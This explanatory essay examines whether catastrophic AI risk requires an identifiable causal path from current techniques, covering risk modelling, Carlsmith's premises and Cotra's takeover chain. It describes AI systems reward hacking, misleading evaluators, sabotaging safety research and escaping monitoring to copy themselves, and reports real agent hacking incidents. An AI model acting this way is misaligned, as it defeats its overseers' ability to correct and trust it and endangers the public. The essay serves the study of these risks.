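# Must a catastrophic AI risk have an identifiable causal path from current techniques?

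## What it means for an AI risk to have a causal path

A catastrophic AI risk is a chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death or severe, widespread disruption of society. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Researchers, company executives and lawmakers disagree about whether such risks deserve action now. Much of the disagreement is over the demand to show how the methods developers use today would lead to the harm.

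The terms used to discuss AI risk are loosely defined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "risk" itself: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. People who write rules often need a numerical threshold, which varies from rule to rule. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most capable models, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

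A causal path is a sequence of events, each making the next possible or more likely, that leads from an AI system to a harm. "Current techniques" are the methods behind today's leading systems. As Kraus (2025) describes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, engineers arrange billions of numbers into a network and run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts them over trillions of words of text. Developers then train the network further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and many of them run the result as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Nobody can work out a trained network's behaviour by reading its numbers the way an engineer can read ordinary software line by line, which is one reason it is difficult to trace a path from these methods to a future harm.

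People asked for such a path before these systems existed. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub shared in February 2015, he said that he saw no "realistic path from the stuff we work on today" to software that turns evil. He said he didn't work on preventing that outcome for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he repeated the comparison and added that AI was "still very limited". He had evidence for this in the translation programs of the time, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence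 but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

AI systems have changed greatly since Ng made his argument. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had neared the company's "critical" level for cyberattack. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal by a person. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an OpenAI agent had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Ng's evidence about weak systems is therefore out of date, but his request for a causal path still applies, because a system can be capable without having any route to catastrophe.

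### Three claims

Someone who asks for a causal path may mean that every harm has one, that someone can identify the path beforehand, or that action is justified only once someone has identified it. Identifying a path here means writing it down before the harm occurs, in steps specific enough to check.

It is trivially true that every harm has a causal path. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) uses this example for another purpose, but it also shows that a harm can have a complete causal path when no creature exists that could describe it. The objection "this risk has no causal path" is therefore ambiguous. The speaker may mean that the harm cannot happen or that nobody knows how it would happen,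 and these two claims need different evidence.

Whether someone can identify the path beforehand depends on what people know, and may vary from one risk to the next. Nielsen gives two reasons to expect difficulty. First, a sufficiently detailed description of a path to mass death is also a set of instructions, so adding detail to the argument adds to the danger. Second, a path that people can describe in full does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence, so if a harm depended on a system far more intelligent than its makers, they would probably miss the decisive steps. He does not consider the second barrier absolute, since such a system would still have to obey the laws of physics. He also concedes that the difficulty is the same whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney". The failure to identify a path therefore doesn't support the claim that a risk is real, and it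 is only weak evidence against that claim.

A causal path can also be known to one person but not to the public, or take decades to identify. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told a journalist that he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Taylor had identified at least part of a path that the public had not. Nielsen's other example is human-caused global warming. In the early twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about it because they trusted different simplified models, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

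People disagree about whether a path to catastrophe can be foreseen and about whether action must wait until one is identified, and a view on one question does not by itself settle the other. Ng's 2015 remark connects the two with an extra premise, that he did not know how to work productively on a danger so distant. The premise is reasonable for measures that need a target, such as a filter on one kind of dangerous request. It has less force against measures that would help with many dangers, such as the ability to shut a system down. Nielsen traces much of the disagreement to "differing thresholds for conviction". Some people want concrete, direct proof of a catastrophe before they act, and others find rough models and incomplete scenarios sufficient.

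### Two readings of "from current techniques"

Even people who agree that a path must start from current techniques can disagree about where those techniques have to appear in it.

On the same-methods reading, developers build the harmful system itself with today's methods, perhaps on a much larger scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a claim of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review of the book, Kraus quotes their thesis that if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build a superintelligence, a system better than every human at almost every mental task, everyone will die. Kraus notes that they are not worried about any system that exists now, so the harmlessness of today's chatbots does not refute their claim.

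On the stepping-stone reading, today's methods lead to different ones. Companies use current systems to automate AI research, the automated researchers find new methods, and a system built with those methods does the harm. OpenAI has set a threshold for this possibility. One sign of "critical" self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The company says it is concerned that new capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than its oversight could find and contain them.

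Whether a risk has a causal path can depend on which reading is used. In 2015 Ng held that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If he was right, a harm that requires human-level AI has no path on the same-methods reading. It could still have one on the stepping-stone reading, since current systems might help to find the new algorithms, but nobody could specify that step in advance. Tests on present models are fairly direct evidence about a later system of the same type, but on the stepping-stone reading they are mainly evidence about the stage before the new algorithms are found.

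Some arguments do not start from current techniques. In a 2025 essay, Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists and sets aside whether it came from large language models or from something else. Even if his argument is correct, it covers only the path from superintelligence to catastrophe and leaves out how current techniques would lead to superintelligence.

### Degrees of detail

People who ask for a path seldom say how detailed it must be. The least detailed version only names an outcome, such as "AI could help someone start a pandemic." Ng heard claims with about this much detail when he asked worried people how AI might cause human extinction. He reports in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their answers amounted to "it could happen", and he compares refuting them to proving that radio waves from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here.

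An outline adds the order of events. For example, a person wants to cause mass death, an AI system supplies expertise that the person lacks, the person obtains materials and produces a pathogen, and public health measures fail to stop its spread. A biologist or a police force could now dispute each step. A threat model also specifies who the actor is and which capabilities each step requires. The most demanding version gives each step a probability, conditional on the earlier steps, and bases those probabilities on measurement. For catastrophes that have never occurred, some of the figures will rest on judgement however careful the work is.

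Narrative detail is different from a causal path, though the two are easily confused. A story can be specific at every point and still leave readers with little basis for judging how likely the whole is. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a fictional AI system named Sable, which steals a copy of its own trained network, runs it unmonitored, starts a pandemic and goes on to cover the Earth with power plants. Kraus objects that the story depends on the convenient assumptions that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers.

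### Three examples

Three examples cover most of the range of causal paths, from one that people have largely written down to one that may not be possible to write as a single sequence.

Example A is AI help with a biological attack. Swoboda and colleagues outline a mechanism in which AI systems gather and explain expert knowledge, so that more people could make a biological weapon, while gene synthesis gets cheaper. OpenAI has turned part of this outline into a threshold. A model reaches the "high" level if it gives meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 provide, to people with only basic relevant training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. The human part of the path has a precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and attempted several attacks, which killed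 dozens of people but fell far short of its aims. The open questions in example A are mostly about quantity, such as how much a model helps and how far an outbreak would spread. Nielsen also concedes that nobody knows whether the worst virus he imagines could exist.

Example B is the escape of AI agents from their developer's control. It belongs under loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning in order:

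1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with goals that they did not intend.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so the system is likely to pursue both.
3. Its capabilities may come to exceed those of humans, possibly because it improves itself.
4. When people notice the problem and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists.
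5. By then it is capable enough for the resistance to succeed.

People have written down only part of this path in a form that others can check. The hacking incidents of 2026 resemble its early stages. An analysis in Just Security calls them "warning shots" and real-world evidence of misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. It also describes the harm as limited and easy to recover from, so the later steps remain untested. In 2025, OpenAI judged that its threat models for autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown, were too immature for the category of risks it tracks most closely.

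Example C is a gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions. A firm automates a department because its rivals have done so, a ministry lets a model rank applications, and voters and managers come to rely on advice they cannot check. Each step is reasonable for those who take it, and none causes the harm alone. The path is diffuse because it consists of many small contributions by many systems and people, with no attacker and no moment of escape. Nielsen gives some precedents for parts of this path. Financial firms already leave trading decisions to algorithms, which contributed to the brief market crash of 2010, and he doubts that society could simply turn off the large social media platforms, because so many interests now depend on them. Ng himself, in the 2015 interview, thought the effect of machines on jobs was a bigger worry than evil software, and example C begins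 with much the same effect.

### The main positions

Ng holds that a danger without a realistic path from present work does not merit effort now. OpenAI made an identifiable "causal pathway" one of five formal criteria for the risks it tracks.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend an outcome-based argument, which holds that a result is likely even though the steps leading to it are unpredictable. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they give the example of a match against the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human opponent, even though the opponent cannot predict its moves. Kasirzadeh argues that the conventional discussion of existential risk from AI concentrates on sudden, decisive events and neglects a different type of causal path, in which smaller harms accumulate until society can no longer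 absorb a shock.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and a priori terms". They put forward military cyber agents as a credible path to catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of extinction, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody has a crystal ball, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. He argued that because experts disagree about which scenario will come true, governments should invest in seeing further ahead and guard against the catastrophic scenarios. But he also said that computer science arguments explain how each of these outcomes could happen.

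## Writing down a causal path and estimating its probability

Engineers who design nuclear plants and aircraft write out the sequences of failures that could kill people, estimate the chance of each failure, and combine the estimates. In 2025 several research groups tried to adapt these methods to AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers who sign it to do similar work. The methods break a scenario such as "an AI system escapes and does great harm" into steps that people can dispute one at a time. The calculated probability is usually much less reliable than the list of steps.

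### The parts of a path

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a well-formed scenario must name a hazard, the conditions already in place, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. The following illustration, with invented details, shows how the procedure could apply to example B, the escape of AI agents from their developer's control.

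1. The hazard is a model that can break out of its test environment and keep running elsewhere.
2. The preconditions are that the test environment has some connection to the internet and that there are computers outside which the model could rent or take over.
3. The intermediate events are that the model tries to escape, copies itself to outside machines, and gains enough money and computing power to keep going.
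4. The barriers are the developer's monitoring, which may stop the attempt, and the cloud companies and governments that may shut down the copies later.
5. The harm is that the copies disable power and hospital systems in many countries for long enough to cause mass death.

Writing out the path this way exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in a looser argument. For example, someone who argues that a capable model will escape may not have considered whether its test environment has an internet connection. The list of barriers also helps sceptics, who can name the safeguard they think would hold and explain why.

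*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a shorter form with only a hazard, an event and a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper covers six risks this way, including sudden and gradual loss of control, and maps an example scenario for each as a flowchart. Chin does this because he finds a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current capabilities to a catastrophe, which is close to Ng's complaint. He assigns no probabilities, but others can estimate them or dispute the steps.

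Touzet and colleagues point out that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do. A test score doesn't cover who would use the model, what they would attack or what would stop them. It is an input to a risk estimate, and the risk can be low despite a high score if there is a strong barrier later in the causal path.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from a first event and works forward, splitting in two at each point where a safeguard could hold or fail. In one example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree splits first on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it splits on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The branches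 end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to widespread power failure, so the tree includes the harmless endings that a story about a catastrophe tends to leave out.

A fault tree starts from the failure and works backward to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND gates, which require all the causes below them to occur, and OR gates, which require only one. In the escape example, the failure "monitoring does not stop the attempt" happens if the monitoring software misses the attempt, or if the software raises an alarm and the staff respond too late. If the software misses one attempt in five, and the staff are too late for one in eight of the attempts it catches, the probability of this failure is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125) = 0.3.

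Fault trees also help analysts find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The monitoring example has two, each with a single member, so one failure by the software or the staff defeats the barrier. If the developer added an independent automatic shutdown, the monitoring and the shutdown would both have to fail, and the analyst would multiply their probabilities of failure under an AND gate.

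Analysts often use the two trees together, with an event tree for the main sequence of events and a fault tree for each barrier along it. According to Touzet and colleagues, Barrett and Baum applied fault trees to AI in 2017, mapping the main paths to a catastrophe from superintelligence. They assigned no numbers to these paths and described the model as a foundation for later quantitative work.

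### Multiplying the steps

An analyst gets the probability of a whole path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Each step's probability must be conditional, meaning it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. The table splits the escape example into five steps with invented probabilities, then shows the effect of a modest error in every step.

| Step, given all the steps above it | Estimate | Estimate × 1.5 | Estimate ÷ 1.5 |
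|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, a developer trains a model that can escape and keep running elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The model tries to escape | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Monitoring fails to stop the attempt | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The copies gain enough resources to run for months | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The copies cause mass death before anyone shuts them down | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Whole path | 0.6% | about 4.6% | about 0.08% |

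The highest total is about 58 times the lowest. Few people would consider 0.3 and 0.45 a serious disagreement about whether monitoring will fail, especially without good data. But if two people differ by the same ratio on every step, in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 7.6. One may think the path deserves urgent work while the other thinks it can wait, even though they don't disagree much about any single step.

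Errors in the five estimates can partly cancel. If each estimate were independently as likely to be too high as too low by a factor of 1.5, the combined estimate would be off by only a factor of 1.5 in five cases out of eight, and all the errors would go in the same direction in just one case out of sixteen. But errors often have a common cause. Someone who overrates the abilities of future AI systems will probably overrate the chances that a model can escape, that its copies will gain resources, and that they will survive attempts to stop them.

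The number of attempts can matter even more, and the table counts only one. The last three steps together give a 3% chance of disaster per attempt. If the model made twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 46%, and the total for the path would be about 9%, fifteen times the original figure. Twenty independent attempts are unlikely, because a developer who caught the first would probably strengthen the monitoring or withdraw the model. Still, anyone who reads a figure for a path should check whether it applies to one attempt, one year or one decade.

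Some conclusions hold despite these errors. If better monitoring cut the probability of the third step from 0.3 to 0.15 without changing the other four, the total would halve, whatever those four were. An analyst who doesn't trust the 0.6% estimate can therefore still use the path to compare safeguards.

### Where the numbers come from

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues make the most detailed recent attempt to replace invented numbers with estimates. They treat risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful sequence, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the first quantity into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, so the calculation explicitly includes repeated attempts. They developed and tested the method on cyberattacks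 and measured harm in dollars.

They work in six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The categories in their example yield 560 combinations, which they cut down by looking at past attacks and removing implausible pairings.
2. They break each scenario into steps that an expert could estimate.
3. They estimate each step without AI, mainly from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies.
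4. They choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, that resemble the steps of the attack.
5. They ask experts how much a model's help would change each estimate. For instance, if a given task were the hardest coding task a model could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a certain type of malware?
6. They combine the answers by computer simulation.

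The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers together and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every step, calculates the result and repeats this many times, which yields a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in one run from the same expert, so if an expert is optimistic about everything, that shared error shows in the spread of results instead of averaging out.

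To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they also gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and his field has a long record of attacks to compare estimates with. A reviewer checking the probability that escaped AI agents gain resources for months would have much less evidence to use.

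A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of the two human comparison groups. This gives modest support for using such estimates, but any risk figure that includes them depends partly on one AI system's judgement of how dangerous other AI systems are.

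The method has limits that matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime. The ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about the average, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such events separately. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

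Murray and colleagues also concede that their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack. Experts had told them that AI might bring new combinations, with an AI agent itself as the attacker, but they thought these were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the following twelve months. They wrote this in December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Selecting scenarios based on past attacks would tend to miss a path like this, though one incident doesn't show that they misjudged how much of the risk such attacks make up.

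Other researchers deliberately use rougher numbers. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, a 2025 framework by Wisakanto and co-authors multiplies only three terms: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if it is misused. It then places the result in a broad band of likelihood, which Wisakanto and co-authors consider more suitable for rare and severe events with little historical data. The escape example supports using bands, since a range from one in a thousand to one in twenty summarizes the table more fairly than 0.6% does.

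An alternative is to skip the steps and ask experts about the outcome. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to evaluate 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts estimated a one in five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm ..." within five years. This estimate is hard to examine because a model could gain a dangerous capability without anyone dying, and a reader who thinks one in five is too high cannot tell which step they and the experts disagree on.

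### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put a number on a whole path to existential catastrophe is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns systems that are highly capable at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people and resources would gain them. In the 2021 version he gave six premises about what happens by 2070, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones:

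1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
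5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about 15% of its value would double the product.

AI companies now build and sell agents that plan and use tools, which makes the first two premises more plausible than they were in 2021. But even if both were certain, Carlsmith's other four probabilities would multiply to only about 10%. Most of his doubt was about whether developers could make these systems safe, whether a failure would do damage on that scale, and whether it would then spread until nobody could reverse it. People who now accept or reject his conclusion because of the pace of AI progress are therefore focusing on the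 premises that affect his estimate less.

His argument only partly meets the demand for a path from current techniques. He defines the systems by what they can do, regardless of how they are built, so a single number, the 65% in the first premise, covers all the development from today's methods to such systems. The later premises are detailed enough to dispute one by one, but the probabilities are his own judgements rather than figures derived from measurements.

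### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues from outcomes instead, objects that almost any claim will look unlikely if an analyst divides it into enough steps and assigns each one a reasonable-looking probability. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, assumed a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

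Three habits make the product of the step probabilities too low. First, people are reluctant to use numbers close to 1. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.99, the whole path has a probability of about 90%, but a cautious analyst who writes 0.9 for each gets 35%. Second, people forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In the escape example, someone might look at how well monitoring works on present models and put its chance of failure at 0.1. But by that point in the path, the model can escape and is trying to, and such a model is probably also better at avoiding detection. Third, people treat a step as necessary when the harm could happen without it.

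The reply is that multiplying the probabilities introduces no bias. If every step is necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, their product is the probability of the whole path, however many steps it is divided into. The errors come from the estimates, and a single estimate for the whole path can also be wrong. People overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, and Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may give too much weight to a widely discussed theoretical risk. A vivid story like the one about Sable can have the same effect.

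Murray and colleagues accept part of the objection. They find small steps easier to estimate and to connect to tests, but they warn that finer splitting forces the analyst to model particular routes and so leaves out some real ones. An expert asked whether a government hacking team will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such teams succeed, including by routes nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary, avoid counting the same obstacle twice, and stop splitting when another split would add more error than it removes.

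Risk modellers can correct for missing paths by adding a standard "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by some path outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to keep the calculation simple, and say they do not claim to have included every path. Setting the term to zero biases the result downward. The size of the bias depends on which paths were left out, and it is hard to know whether an important one is missing. This is called the completeness problem. Small probabilities from known paths can also add up. Ten independent paths with a 0.6% chance each give a total chance of about 5.8%.

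The objection is strongest against long chains of steps that each seem about 50% likely, and weaker against five or six broad steps whose probabilities are carefully conditioned on the earlier steps, which is roughly what Carlsmith offers. An analyst can check the result by also estimating the probability of the outcome directly. If the two estimates are far apart, the analyst can look for a missing route to the outcome, a step that isn't necessary, or a story that was more persuasive than the evidence justified.

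### Working back from extinction

Carlsmith's path ends with humanity losing power, whether or not people survive. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, examined the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

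Their method resembles a fault tree, since they fixed the final harm and looked for ways to reach it. They counted only the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They also assumed an AI system that wanted this result, and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Some people would survive and might rebuild the population.
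- A pandemic was a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Even so, the team could not rule out that deliberately designed pathogens would come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable. The team could not rule out the deliberate mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases, if an AI system could keep it hidden from international monitoring.

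The team concluded that an AI system would have to do four things to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. In a fault tree these would sit under an AND gate, because the attempt fails if any one is missing. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

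The study gives some support to each side. Sceptics can point out that nuclear war, one of the most familiar routes, probably falls short, and that the other two need an unusual combination of abilities. But the team began as sceptics with a hypothesis to defend and still could not exclude those two routes, which supports those who are worried. Vermeer's article gives no probability for either, and he doubts that such forecasts are of much use to policymakers. All three routes were already known dangers, so the result cannot rule out a route that nobody has thought of.

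Since every path passes through weapons, pathogens or chemical plants, Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would lower the risk of extinction whether or not an AI system was the cause, and because they act near the end of a path, they can work even when nobody has identified how it begins.

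### What a path must show beyond a severe disaster

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and a causal path to each kind needs its own final steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The paper is a preprint dated 8 October 2026 and has not been through formal peer review. It is a conceptual analysis with no new data and no numerical estimate of the risk.

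They argue that evidence of a severe disaster does not establish any of these outcomes. Anyone proposing a path through a disaster must also explain why attempts to intervene failed, why the survivors could not adapt or rebuild, and why the loss was permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. For instance, a long collapse does not show that recovery is impossible, because the society may still recover later. Carlsmith's fifth premise is a good place to apply this test, because its single estimate of 40% covers both the growth of AI power and its permanence.

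Sienicki and Sienicki give the probability of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe as p × (1 − Q), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. In the escape example, p is 0.6%. If Q were 95%, another invented figure, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this path would be 0.03%. Someone could therefore accept the whole path to mass death and still think extinction far less likely. Better preparation for recovery would also reduce the existential risk without changing any of the first five steps.

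The product covers only outcomes that follow a catastrophe. Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, as in example C, and never regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki give this possibility a separate term, which an analyst has to add to the total because leaving it out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

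## Checking each link against current AI systems

Carlsmith's argument sets out a causal path in careful steps and gives a probability for each, but the path begins with a machine that nobody knows how to build.

A reader can check whether a causal path starts from current techniques by asking, for each step, whether developers already train and run systems in the way it assumes and whether anyone has seen the event it describes. An event seen in ordinary use is stronger evidence than one seen in an experiment designed to produce it.

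Seeing two steps separately does not show that one leads to the other. If one model cheats on its tests and a different model steals passwords, researchers still don't know whether cheating makes a model more likely to steal. To find out, they have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned to cheat, and compare how often each one steals.

The best-known path from present methods to loss of control dates from 2022. It is therefore old enough to compare with what happened afterwards.

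### The chain proposed in 2022

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagined a company called Magma that trains one large network, Alex. Alex practises many kinds of difficult work, and human evaluators and other measures of performance reward it for good results. The story then runs as follows:

1. Training makes Alex competent at a wide range of tasks, and makes it behave acceptably as far as its evaluators can tell.
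2. Alex becomes able to make creative plans for long-term goals.
3. Alex comes to understand what kind of system it is, how Magma trains it and how its evaluators think.
4. Because the evaluators make mistakes, Alex earns more reward by looking safe and sometimes misleading them than by being honest throughout.
5. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research, human control weakens, and taking control becomes the best way to secure reward or almost anything else.

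Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, the training method kept working as models grew, and companies took only basic precautions against a takeover. She found the assumption about the training method plausible. She adopted the other two to show what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover, and she called the exact scenario she described "very unlikely". Because her forecast is conditional, it would not be refuted by a company taking serious precautions.

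Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, proposed much the same chain and tied it to published experiments. They assumed that the reinforcement learning would rely on human ratings. Their argument uses four ideas:

- Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want.
- Situational awareness is the ability to pick out knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances and to use it.
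- A system has a goal if it consistently chooses its actions by predicting whether they will bring about some favoured outcome. The goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what people widely want from AI, such as honesty.
- Power-seeking means gathering resources, influence and protection from interference.

They gave three reasons why training might produce a misaligned goal. Human raters might make the same mistake across many tasks, so that the system learns to be convincing instead of truthful. The system might fixate on the scoring mechanism itself. Or it might come to pursue something the designers never meant to reward, such as gaining resources, for its own sake because it so often accompanied reward.

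The evidence then was mostly small-scale. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had succeeded. In another, an agent that needed keys to open boxes kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. In a later revision, Ngo and colleagues added that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own design and training. They acknowledged that many of their concepts remained abstract and informal.

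Developers now also rely on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This differs from the training that Ngo and colleagues assumed, but it doesn't remove the first link, because automatic scorers also have gaps.

### Misbehaviour learned in training

AI models now commonly score well on tests without doing the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every leading model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Cheating on a programming test is a nuisance, but the important question for the 2022 chain is whether learning to cheat changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Two experiments from 2025 provide evidence on this.

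In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Another version, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that said it was for a security class, did not develop this wider fault. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent dishonesty of supplying it seems to have mattered.

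The other experiment, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), tested reward hacking directly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme in which cheating would earn reward. When the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time, although nobody had trained it to do them. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

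Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks with tools. This resembles Ngo and colleagues' prediction that correcting a system may remove only the misbehaviour its supervisors look for.

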